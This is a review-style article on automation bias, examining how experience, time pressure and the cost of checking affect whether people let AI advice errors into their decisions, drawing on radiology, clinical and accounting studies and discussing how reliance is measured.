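# How expertise, time pressure and the cost of checking affect which AI errors people let through

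## How an AI error enters a person's work and how this is measured

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a recruiter reviews applicants a program has already ranked. Employers, patients and often the law expect that person to catch the system's mistakes, but often the person does not. Error propagation occurs when an AI system's mistake ends up in a person's final answer or work. Researchers studied similar errors in cockpits and hospital wards well before modern AI, mostly as automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

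There are three main explanations for why people let wrong suggestions through. They may not know enough to recognise the mistake, they may know enough but defer to the system because they believe it is more likely to be right, or they may be unwilling to spend the time and effort a proper check would take. An employer who blames ignorance will pay for training, but the training will do little if the real problem is that nobody has time to check.

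### Noticing, checking and overriding

A hospital case shows how an error enters a person's work, although the machine involved was a dispensing cabinet, not an AI system. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a patient who was due to receive 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. The cabinet's screen showed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, assumed the screen was correct, and gave one dose of the wrong drug. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

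To stop the error, someone had to notice that something might be wrong, check which entry was right, and then override the screen. The nurse did notice, and checking the original order would have shown which entry was right. The nurse could then have left the capsule in the cabinet.

Errors are harder to notice when no second document shows that the computer is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, leading to unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. The evidence of the error was in the tracing itself, so only someone who reads tracings well would find it. People can also know that a suggestion is wrong and still let it stand. Bengio and colleagues report that in an experiment with 2,784 people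 who labelled data with AI help, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

All of these are errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output. People also make errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In that case the person has no suggestion to doubt and has to look for problems on their own.

### Expertise, time pressure and the cost of a check

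Expertise means knowledge of a task and skill at it, such as reading mammograms or marking essays. It is different from familiarity with AI, and the two can have opposite effects on how often people accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people new to a task followed wrong advice more often, though experienced people also followed it. Experience with a particular system sometimes made people less careful. In one experiment, they monitored the machine less closely as they got used to it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most had the best balance. A study that records only "years of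 experience" may therefore fail to separate task expertise from familiarity with the system or general knowledge of AI.

Time pressure is a time limit that is short for the task. In most experiments the limit is a countdown, and in most jobs it comes from the workload. Verification cost is the time, effort and knowledge needed to find out whether an AI output is right, and it varies widely. Anyone can check that 17 times 23 is 391 with one multiplication, but checking a suggested diagnosis may take a second scan and a specialist to read it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. This went against the prevailing view that the bias comes from doing several tasks at once.

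Expertise makes many checks easier, because the expert knows where to look, and a deadline makes each minute of checking harder to spare. An experiment that varies one of these conditions may therefore also change another by accident.

Calling expertise, time pressure or the cost of checking a moderator means that it changes the size of an effect, here the effect of wrong AI advice on a person's result. Experts make fewer mistakes than novices even without AI, so finding that they also make fewer with it is not evidence that expertise is a moderator.

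### Four combinations of judgment and advice

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations, and in each one the final answer can be right or wrong.

| First judgment | AI advice | If the final answer is right | If the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
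| Right | Right | Sound agreement | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Successful resistance | Over-reliance (negative consultation) |
| Wrong | Right | Successful correction | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Independent recovery | Over-reliance (false confirmation) |

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice and answering wrongly. A negative consultation is a narrower case of over-reliance, in which a person abandons a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. It is the clearest sign that the advice did harm, because the person was right before seeing it.

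False confirmation is harder to detect. It happens when a person starts out with a wrong answer and the AI system gives the same one, so the person's answer does not change. The advice may still have done harm if the person would otherwise have kept looking, and it may make them more confident in the mistake. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with AI help even when they kept a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

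Researchers have not agreed on names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three naming schemes. Ten studies used the plain scheme in the table. Another ten used a scheme that leaves out every case in which the person and the AI system agreed from the start, so it does not count false confirmation. The other two used a scheme that applies the term "beneficial over-reliance" when a person who starts out wrong accepts correct advice. The same term can therefore describe a failure in one paper and a success in another.

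The table also assumes only two possible answers. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI system can choose different wrong ones. If the doctor then switches to the AI's diagnosis, she has followed wrong advice without giving up a right answer. Her accuracy stays the same, though her patient may now get a more dangerous treatment.

### One reviewer, four rates

The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the advice, but it is not very informative. If two people each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without communicating. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found agreement of up to 81% in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. They object to using agreement to measure reliance because, without knowing what a person thought before seeing the advice,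 nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything.

Recording the first judgment helps, but a researcher still has to choose which set of cases to divide by. For example, a hypothetical reviewer judges 200 yes-or-no cases, and the AI's advice is wrong in 40 of them. Before seeing the advice, the reviewer is right in 25 of those 40 cases and wrong in 15. After seeing it, the reviewer switches to the wrong answer in 10 of the 25 cases and stays wrong in all 15 others.

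| What the researcher counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice (25) | Cases with wrong advice (40) | 62.5% |
| Negative consultations (10) | Right first judgments that met wrong advice (25) | 40% |
| Negative consultations (10) | Cases with wrong advice (40) | 25% |
| Negative consultations (10) | All cases (200) | 5% |

Both 62.5% and 5% correctly describe the same reviewer, so an author can alarm or reassure readers by choosing which to report. The 5% also depends on how often the AI system errs. If the system had been wrong twice as often and the reviewer had behaved the same way, that figure would have been 10%, while the other three rates would not have changed.

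The 40% is the most useful of the four for most questions about people, as opposed to questions about the total harm from a system, because it covers only the cases in which the person had a right answer to lose. Its complement, the 60% of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice, is called relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgments that people corrected after right advice. The two measures need to be read together, because a person who ignores all advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. The 40% is based on only 25 of the 200 cases, and Campagner and colleagues point out that rates calculated from part of a sample have wider margins of error.

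### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a price or a dose, a person can follow advice partway. The standard measure is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60, and settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it entirely scores 1.

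Scores sometimes fall outside that range. A final answer of 70 overshoots the advice and scores 1.5, while a final answer of 35 moves away from it and scores −0.25. Many researchers therefore use a bounded version, which turns every value above 1 into 1 and every value below 0 into 0. This keeps a few odd answers from distorting an average, but it treats a person who moved away from the advice the same as one who ignored it. Another version takes the absolute value of both distances, so a final answer of 30, ten steps away from the advice, scores 0.5, the same as a final answer of 50.

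Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally good, so by that standard people gave advice somewhat too little weight on average. The gap between 32% and 48% also shows how much an adviser's reputation can change people's estimates before they assess the advice itself.

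The weight of advice does not depend on the true value. In the example, moving from 40 to 50 gives a weight of 0.5 whether the true value is 60, in which case the move halves the person's error, or 40, in which case it makes a correct answer wrong. The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, so it cannot be used to measure false confirmation.

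### Baselines, and what a moderator is in numbers

Even a well-chosen rate can mislead without a baseline, which is how well the same or comparable people do the same task without AI. For example, novices and experts might judge the same difficult cases, some with wrong AI advice and some with no advice.

| Group | Wrong without AI | Wrong with wrong AI advice | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
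| Novices | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Experts | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The advice raised the novices' error rate by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%, and the experts' by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. The middle column of percentages shows only the error rates with advice, so reading it alone would make novices seem more likely to let AI errors through.

The moderating effect is the difference between those two differences. Here it is 20 percentage points, and the wrong advice hurt experts more. To show that inexperience lets AI errors through, an experimenter would need all four percentages and a difference in the other direction. Deadlines make people worse at most tasks with or without AI, so showing that a deadline makes wrong advice more harmful also requires four results, with and without the advice, both under a deadline and without one.

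The comparison can also depend on whether losses are measured as a number of right answers or as a share of them, because novices who already fail half the time have fewer right answers to lose. In this example, the novices lost 10 of their 50 right answers (a fifth) and the experts lost 30 of 90 (a third), so the experts lost more by either measure. In other cases, the two measures could rank the groups differently.

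Real experiments often have only part of this design. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which accuracy was lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, by about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists and about 37 among very experienced ones. The difference between the two gaps favours expertise, but each gap mixes the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

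### How often it happens

Goddard's thesis contains the full version of a review she published with two colleagues in 2012, and it is still the usual starting point. The review covers 74 studies, 26 of them from aviation and 30 from healthcare, and all of them older than today's AI systems. Four healthcare studies were similar enough to pool, three on computer readings of heart tracings and one on nurses checking drug infusion orders. Participants given wrong computer advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for comparable participants without it. Across the pooled studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

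Bad advice raised the failure rate by about 12 points, from 42% to 54%, which is a serious effect in a hospital. Most of the failures would probably have happened without the advice, so the 54% alone overstates how often people follow bad advice.

Goddard also collected four studies that counted negative consultations, which made up 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the lowest figure, doctors changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after advice in 12% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 6%, a net improvement. None of the four studies had a control for this outcome, which matters because people who reconsider a right answer sometimes abandon it even without advice. Five years later, Lyell and Coiera still found that few studies had tested automation bias against a control condition.

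Romeo and Conti cover more recent work, with 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 and 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study. They agree with Goddard that professional experience protects people, and they give more weight to how hard it is to verify an output. They add AI knowledge as a factor separate from professional skill, and they find that explanations attached to AI advice often fail to help people spot mistakes. Their evidence on time pressure is thin, since their list of causes cites only one experiment on it, with 40 participants. In three of the 35 studies, researchers found no automation bias and concluded that people mainly accept advice that fits what they already think.

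Their review gives no pooled estimate to compare with the 26%. It also has a weakness it could hardly avoid, which is that the 35 studies most often measure agreement with wrong AI advice, the measure that most needs a baseline. When such a study finds that experts agreed with wrong advice less often, part of the reason may be that they were less likely to hold the same wrong view to begin with.

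Clinicians look rather different when the count starts from their first judgment. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulated diagnostic tasks with more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI advice contradicted them, the clinicians switched to the AI's answer only 28% of the time. In all six tasks, those who were right at first and then received wrong advice kept their answer more often than not. Cabitza and colleagues considered the rejection of good advice a bigger problem. The low switching rate alone does not show whether these clinicians recognised bad advice or were reluctant to take any.

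Most of the evidence comes from lay people or online workers rather than professionals. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and they often had no stake in the task. Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Researchers need that first answer to count negative consultations, but asking for it changes behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues tested asking first as one of several remedies for over-reliance, and Romeo and Conti report that these techniques reduced it. Laboratory rates from this two-step design may therefore be too low for workplaces where the tool shows its suggestion first. Researchers can study that situation by comparing people who see the suggestion at once with a separate group who have no AI, but they then cannot tell which individuals had the right answer before seeing the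 advice.

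## The case that inexperience lets errors through

The simplest explanation for why people let an AI system's mistakes through is that they do not know enough to notice them. A doctor who can read a scan unaided forms her own answer, and if the AI system's answer differs, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. A student who cannot read the scan has no answer of his own to compare, so he cannot tell a wrong suggestion from a right one.

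Most novices have an answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but it is less reliable and so does little to help them spot errors. Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes. An expert who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 90 of the 100 cases it gets wrong and, through her own mistakes, in 90 of the 900 it gets right. The AI is therefore wrong in half of their disagreements, so a second look is clearly worthwhile. A novice who is right 60% of the time will disagree with it in 60 of the cases it gets wrong and 360 of those it gets right, so the AI is wrong in only one in seven of their disagreements.

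The novice therefore gets more warnings than the expert, but six out of seven are false alarms, and he gets no warning of 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes. If he always defers to the AI, he will be right in 90% of cases instead of 60%, but he will let through every mistake it makes. Telling him to be more sceptical would not help much, because he would have to reject 360 right answers to catch 60 wrong ones, so he needs to get better at the task instead.

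### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting and information systems, built a theory around this idea in 1998. In the 1980s, large professional firms had invested in expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge so that less experienced staff could use it. A decade later the firms had almost entirely abandoned them, and Arnold and Sutton wanted to know why. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the original eight propositions and adds to them.

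Four of Arnold and Sutton's propositions concern reliance, which they define as taking the system's processes and outputs into account when making one's own decision. Reliance is a matter of degree, and a system cannot dominate someone who does not rely on it. Arnold and Sutton expected reliance to fall as experience grows among people with low to moderate experience. They expected more experienced people to rely on a system more when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it works through a problem in roughly the way an expert would.

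Two more propositions concern the quality of decisions. When the user's expertise does not match the system's, the less expert the user is, the greater the risk of a bad decision. When the two do match, relying more on the system leads to better decisions. Arnold and Sutton pictured the system as an "electronic colleague", with the system and the expert each contributing to the decision as two human specialists would. The last two propositions are that continued use erodes users' own skills and that widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole field.

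They gave two reasons why novices are at risk. A novice often has to collect and interpret the information that goes into the system, and may get that wrong. The novice also lacks the knowledge to judge whether the system's answer is reasonable. In the rest of this section, the researchers prepared the cases themselves, so the experiments tested only the second reason and may understate how much inexperience matters at work.

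The early tests came mostly from accounting and mostly supported the theory. Sutton and colleagues describe a study of insolvency professionals in which a decision aid made novices overreact and increased their bias, while experts used it to temper biases they already had. In a study of internal controls, novices who followed a fixed list of prompts missed weaknesses that were not on the list, and did worse than novices who had to explore for themselves. In another study, junior auditors admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. But new auditors at one large firm thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the software made the work easy, which suggests that people who cannot check an answer may not realise it.

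An experiment on detecting lies fits this argument less well. Novices relied on the decision aid much more than experts did, but both groups tended to ignore it when it contradicted their own judgment. If novices have no basis for doubting a system, they should have been less willing to ignore it.

### The mammography experiment

The study usually cited for modern AI is the 2023 mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its suggestions were all right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

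| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The moderately experienced did hardly better than the beginners, so resistance to bad advice seems to take a long time to develop. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the experiment.

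Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high, an error that can lead to a healthy woman having a biopsy. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on these images, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

Even so, the most experienced readers misread more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and a lack of experience cannot be the reason. The groups' similar scores with right suggestions also don't prove that they were equally skilled, because those suggestions may have raised the beginners' scores to the level of the others, and nobody read the images without AI. The 12 mammograms were also different images from the other 28 and may have been harder.

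### Experiments with better comparisons

Later experiments fix some of these problems. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. In half the scans, the program had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The table gives the share of these false marks where readers were certain there was no aneurysm.

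| Radiologists | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | With the false mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | −40 points |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | −13.3 points |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | none |

This is much stronger evidence that experience is a moderator, because the groups performed similarly without AI and diverged when they used it. The beginners also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of these findings with the AI, compared with 9 without it. But they found all of the real aneurysms with the program, compared with 69% on their own. They followed it whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect of people who cannot tell the difference.

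Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, controlled for the possibility that the wrongly labelled cases are harder. They wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports with the help of a language model and made two versions of each, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case, chosen at random. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. Trainees in their fourth or fifth year did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. When the case described a cancer and the AI estimate suggested a low risk, the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

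The trainees also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The senior trainees' median rating was 5 for sensible estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior trainees' median fell only from 4 to 3. Of the results in this section, this comes closest to showing why inexperience lets errors through, because the study measured whether trainees recognised bad advice as well as whether they followed it. But the test was easy for anyone who knew the field. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones, and the trainees read descriptions of images instead of interpreting the images themselves.

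Expertise may help less when the AI misses something than when it marks something falsely. A false mark directs the reader to one spot, where a specialist can recognise a normal vessel, but an overlooked tumour has no mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a pilot study in which 10 readers of screening mammograms worked first without AI and then with it. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share they detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In healthy cases with false marks, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the AI and 21% without it. The study did not compare readers by experience, but it shows that detection of cancers the AI misses can fall by 32 percentage points even among people who read mammograms professionally.

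### Students and qualified clinicians

The largest of these studies took place in Swedish primary care. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked them whether each ear was healthy, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order with made-up AI suggestions, 18 of them right and three wrong.

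Hedman and colleagues measured automation bias using cases where a person's first answer was right and the advice they then received was wrong. They divided the number of right answers that people gave up by the number they kept. Across all participants, people gave up 174 and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that people gave up half of these right answers, and 1.2 means that they gave up about 54%.

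| Clinical experience | Bias ratio | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Accuracy on the three images without AI | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | about 58% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | about 55% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | about 52% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | about 47% | 56% | 36% |

The ratio falls steadily with experience, as the theory predicts. Hedman and colleagues treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, so they conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. That conclusion is hard to accept, because those doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers and their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18. Experience helped only in relative terms, with the doctors losing about a third of their initial accuracy and the students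 about half.

Some of this switching would have happened without wrong advice. When the AI agreed with a right first answer, participants still switched to a wrong one in 284 of 3,132 cases, or 9%. The rate after wrong advice was much higher, at 54%, but the three images with wrong advice were unusually hard and probably left people less sure of themselves. The students were also the most likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right (about half the time, compared with about 40% for the most experienced doctors), so they were not simply following the AI more.

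Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. They used a real AI system that performed badly, giving the right diagnosis in only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants gave an answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, the two groups gained about the same, 13.0 and 14.7 points.

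Students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not. Rainey and colleagues therefore have good evidence that students change their minds more often, and only weak evidence that students lose more accuracy as a result when the AI is wrong.

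The most dramatic figures come from the weakest study. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians written case records and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In half of the cases, a program highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When its suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made none of their four decisions correctly, while those who had finished their training made four of six correctly (66.7%). The comparison therefore rests on only ten decisions. One of the two cases with wrong suggestions also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, that gave away the diagnosis.

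When the program was right, the trainees did better than the trained clinicians, deciding correctly in 11 of 16 cases (68.75%) compared with 9 of 16 (56.25%). Leroy and colleagues suggest that the trained clinicians' scepticism was useful but sometimes excessive. If so, they would resemble experienced tutors who reject correct advice. With so few decisions, though, this reversal could easily be due to chance.

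### When novices learn the AI's mistakes

So far the novice's own judgment has been weak but independent of the AI. A novice who learns the job while using the AI may lose that independence. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, studied this with 86 medical students and an invented disease. The students looked at simulated tissue samples made up of cells in two colours, and the majority colour determined whether the patient was ill. After a short practice round, each student classified 60 samples. Half of the students, chosen at random, had AI advice. The AI was wrong about 10 of the samples, all of which had the same 40/60 mix of colours. No one received feedback.

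| Samples | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 40/60 mix, AI switched on for the first group: wrong answers | 35% | 1% |
| 40/60 mix, AI switched off: wrong answers | 26% | 1% |
| Even mix, AI switched off: answers that matched the AI's mistake | 76% | 39% |

Most of the effect remained after the researchers took the AI away. It also spread to samples the AI had never labelled. Samples with an even mix of colours have no right answer under the rule, but the students who had worked with the AI mostly classified them in the direction of its mistake. They seem to have learned a slightly different rule from the one in their instructions.

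This would undermine a trainee's main defence against bad advice. A trainee who has learned the system's mistake will reach the same wrong answer independently and feel reassured when the AI's answer matches, so what began as over-reliance becomes false confirmation. They can also carry the mistake to a hospital that does not use the system.

The experiment is weaker support for the claim that ignorance causes the errors in the first place. Students working without AI were wrong only 1% of the time, so those using it knew enough to do the task, yet they still followed the AI in about a third of the cases it got wrong. The experiment also included no group of experts. Vicente and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier experiment in which members of the general public also adopted the AI's mistake, so medical students may be no more prone to this than anyone else.

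Experts' knowledge can also deteriorate, as Arnold and Sutton predicted. Sutton and colleagues describe a company that introduced software for a tax-planning task and dropped it a few years later. By then, the employees who used to do the task could no longer do it on their own. A person with years of experience may therefore be less able to check the system than that experience suggests.

### Small samples and unassigned experience

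Most of these samples are very small. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), a news item from Breastcancer.org, gives the group sizes in the mammography experiment as 11, 11 and 5. The 45.5% for very experienced radiologists therefore comes from five people reading 12 images each. Kim and colleagues had three readers in each group, so one unusually cautious specialist could have changed the result. Recruiting more people does not solve the problem if they all see the same few errors. Hedman and colleagues had 259 participants but used only three wrong suggestions, so different photographs might have produced a different pattern.

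*Augmentation or erosion?* classes findings like these, from single studies and simulated reading experiments, as signals that suggest a hypothesis but do not confirm it. That seems right for the size of the effect. The direction is better supported, because less experienced people lost more in the aneurysm, breast-imaging, radiography and autism studies, which used different tasks and different kinds of AI. The eardrum study agrees if one counts the share of right answers lost. The direction is still not certain, since a small study that found no difference between beginners and experts might never have been published.

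Researchers controlled the advice, so they have good grounds for saying that wrong advice caused extra errors. But they could not randomly assign experience, and a larger sample would not fix that. Senior clinicians are also older, have more authority, and are more used to contradicting others, and people who were bad at the job may have left it. In the aneurysm study, the very experienced readers were certified neuroradiologists and the moderately experienced were general radiologists, so the gap between them could reflect specialist training as much as years of practice. The senior trainees in the breast-imaging study had all completed a rotation in that specialty.

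In the eardrum study, medical students working without AI were right on 64% of all the photographs, the same as doctors with 6 to 10 years of experience, but they gave up their right answers more often. This suggests that something besides skill may matter. The students were somewhat worse on the three images that mattered, at 35% compared with 42%, so a difference in skill may still be part of the explanation. Researchers could test this more directly by training a random half of a group of novices in the task, then giving everyone the same wrong advice. If the trained half kept more of their right answers, knowledge would be the likely cause. If they did not, the advantage of senior clinicians probably comes from something else, such as confidence or the habit of overruling other people.

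## The case that belief and deference let errors through, even among experts

The medical students in Vicente and colleagues' study let AI mistakes through even though they knew enough to do the task without help. A lack of knowledge cannot explain cases like this, and researchers have proposed two other explanations that apply to experts as well as beginners.

Experts can let AI errors through because of confirmation or deference. In confirmation, an expert who has already reached a conclusion accepts advice that agrees with it and discounts advice that does not, so the AI rarely corrects her and may make her surer of a mistake. In deference, the expert believes the machine is more competent than she is and stops examining the case. A warning to trust the system less might help a deferential doctor. But it would lead a doctor who accepts only advice she agrees with to reject even more good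 advice, and any mistake she shares with the system would still get through.

### Advice that agrees

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide who needs which care, and how soon. Participants read patient descriptions and saw recommendations from a mock AI system. They trusted the AI more, and accepted its recommendations more readily, when these matched their own first diagnosis. Participants who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match their diagnosis.

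Bashkirova and Krpan take this as a sign that practitioners could correct faulty AI recommendations, but that can be true only of errors the practitioners would not make themselves. It is also hard to call the behaviour a bias on this evidence, because even an unbiased person would more often accept recommendations they already agree with, since doing so requires no change of mind.

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) describes a Swedish experiment in which 11 physicians judged which of 10 young children were at risk of recurrent ear infections. Each physician made an initial judgment, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation of which risk factors had driven it. They could revise their judgment after seeing the prediction and again after the explanation. Rosenbacke set up the AI to be wrong about four of the children. The table shows what happened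 after the physicians saw the prediction but before they saw the explanation.

| First judgment and AI prediction | Judgments | Changed after the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 31 | 9 (29%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 20 | 6 (30%) |

The physicians changed none of the 59 judgments that the AI agreed with, including the 24 that were wrong. Rosenbacke had them think aloud as they worked, and they puzzled over the cases where the AI contradicted them but did not revisit those where it agreed. One physician said, "I don't change where I'm already correct," although he or she knew only that the AI had given the same answer.

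The explanations changed little here. Only one physician reopened cases of agreement after seeing the explanations. That physician changed two answers, which fixed one error and created another.

For the children the AI misjudged, Rosenbacke attributes 29 of the 33 wrong final answers (88%) to false confirmation. That count is too high, because six of the 29 answers had been right until physicians changed them in response to the AI's prediction, which makes them negative consultations. The remaining 23 make up 70% of the errors. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice. People who are asked the same question twice within minutes usually give the same answer, so many of the 24 shared errors would probably have survived anyway. The interviews are better evidence than the zero in the table, because they suggest that these physicians took agreement as a sign that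 they could move on.

Larger studies of skin cancer diagnosis had similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists left 99% of the errors they shared with a computer classifier unchanged. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published the full counts for 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI system that explained its answers. In 150 of 1,508 diagnoses, the AI and the clinician's first answer were both wrong, and the clinicians kept their wrong answer in 131 of them (87%). They changed 13% of the wrong answers that the AI agreed with, compared with 7% of the right ones, so agreement did not entirely stop them from catching their own mistakes. However, the two readings were at least two weeks apart,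 and some of the changes may only reflect people's inconsistency when they judge the same picture twice.

### What agreement is worth

Stopping when someone else agrees may be good sense. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those (0.64 / 0.68). So a judge who was 80% sure has good reason to be 94% sure after hearing that the other agrees.

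The calculation depends on the two judges' errors being unrelated. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as either judge alone. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions, including a case in between where the judges share half their errors.

| Overlap between the judges' errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
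|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% |
| Half shared | 700 | 100 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Fully shared | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

As the overlap grows, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who sees only that they agree cannot tell which row of the table applies.

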